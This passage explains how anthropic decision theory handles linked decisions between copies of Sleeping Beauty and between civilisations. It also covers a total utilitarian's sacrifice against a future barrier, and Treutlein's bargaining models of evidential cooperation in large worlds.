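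In one of his examples, each copy of Beauty cares only about a shared cause and has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence above its face value. Below £2/3, both kinds of copy want to buy if they assume their decisions are linked, so the assumption is correct. Between £2/3 and about £0.72, the copy that values the coupon more would buy and the other wouldn't, so the assumption would be false. The link therefore depends on the price. Similarly, an altruistic philosopher can't count on selfish ones to copy his bets, because even if they all use ADT, their different goals lead them to different choices.

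Even a few links between civilisations' decisions can have a large effect on how much a total utilitarian will sacrifice. Suppose that our civilisation exists whether the barrier is behind us or ahead, and that if it is ahead, K civilisations, including ours, will decide as we do. A total utilitarian will then sacrifice up to BpK/(K + 1). With the earlier numbers, this is 25 if no other civilisation is linked to ours, 33 if one is, and 45 if nine are.

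Estimating K is much harder. *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* reviews attempts to apply ADT to the number of spacefaring civilisations and finds that they count different things. Some weigh each possible universe by the number of our exact copies, while another weighs it by the resources that our copies' descendants would control. If the universe is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously, exact copies probably don't exist. The results would then depend on how strongly our choices match those of civilisations that merely resemble us, and nobody has measured how strong that match is.

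An agent's decision can also be linked to an opponent's. If the two copies of Beauty on tails were enemies, neither would gain overall from a coupon that both bought, so neither would pay anything for it. MacAskill and colleagues give a milder case, in which an evil twin makes the same choice as you but for half the money, which the twin gives to a harmful cause. This halves the evidential stakes.

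Agents with different goals that aren't directly opposed may still gain from cooperating, but they have to settle how to divide the gains. Armstrong says ADT is incomplete without an agreed way of doing this. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats it as a bargaining problem between agents who can never communicate, so each one has to guess which compromise the others would choose.

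One of Treutlein's models has two types of agent, and each agent can spend its resources on its own type's goals or on the other's. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the first units devoted to any goal do the most good, so both types gain if everyone spends something on both types' goals. When each agent thinks the others are equally likely to be of either type, the best symmetric compromise raises the value each expects by 41%. If each thinks only a quarter of the others are of the other type, the gain is about 5%. The gain is so much smaller because each agent expects less help from the other type and has less reason to give any.

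In less symmetric cases, agents need a rule for choosing the compromise. Treutlein argues that the Nash bargaining solution is a natural choice for agents who must all pick the same solution. It maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. But it isn't always stable, because some agents may do better by making a smaller deal among themselves. It also requires agents to know what would happen without a deal, which is unclear when no negotiation takes place.

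For the main results, Treutlein assumes that each agent's contribution to overall value doesn't depend on what the others do. The results therefore cover total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, but not average utilitarians who count everyone in the universe.
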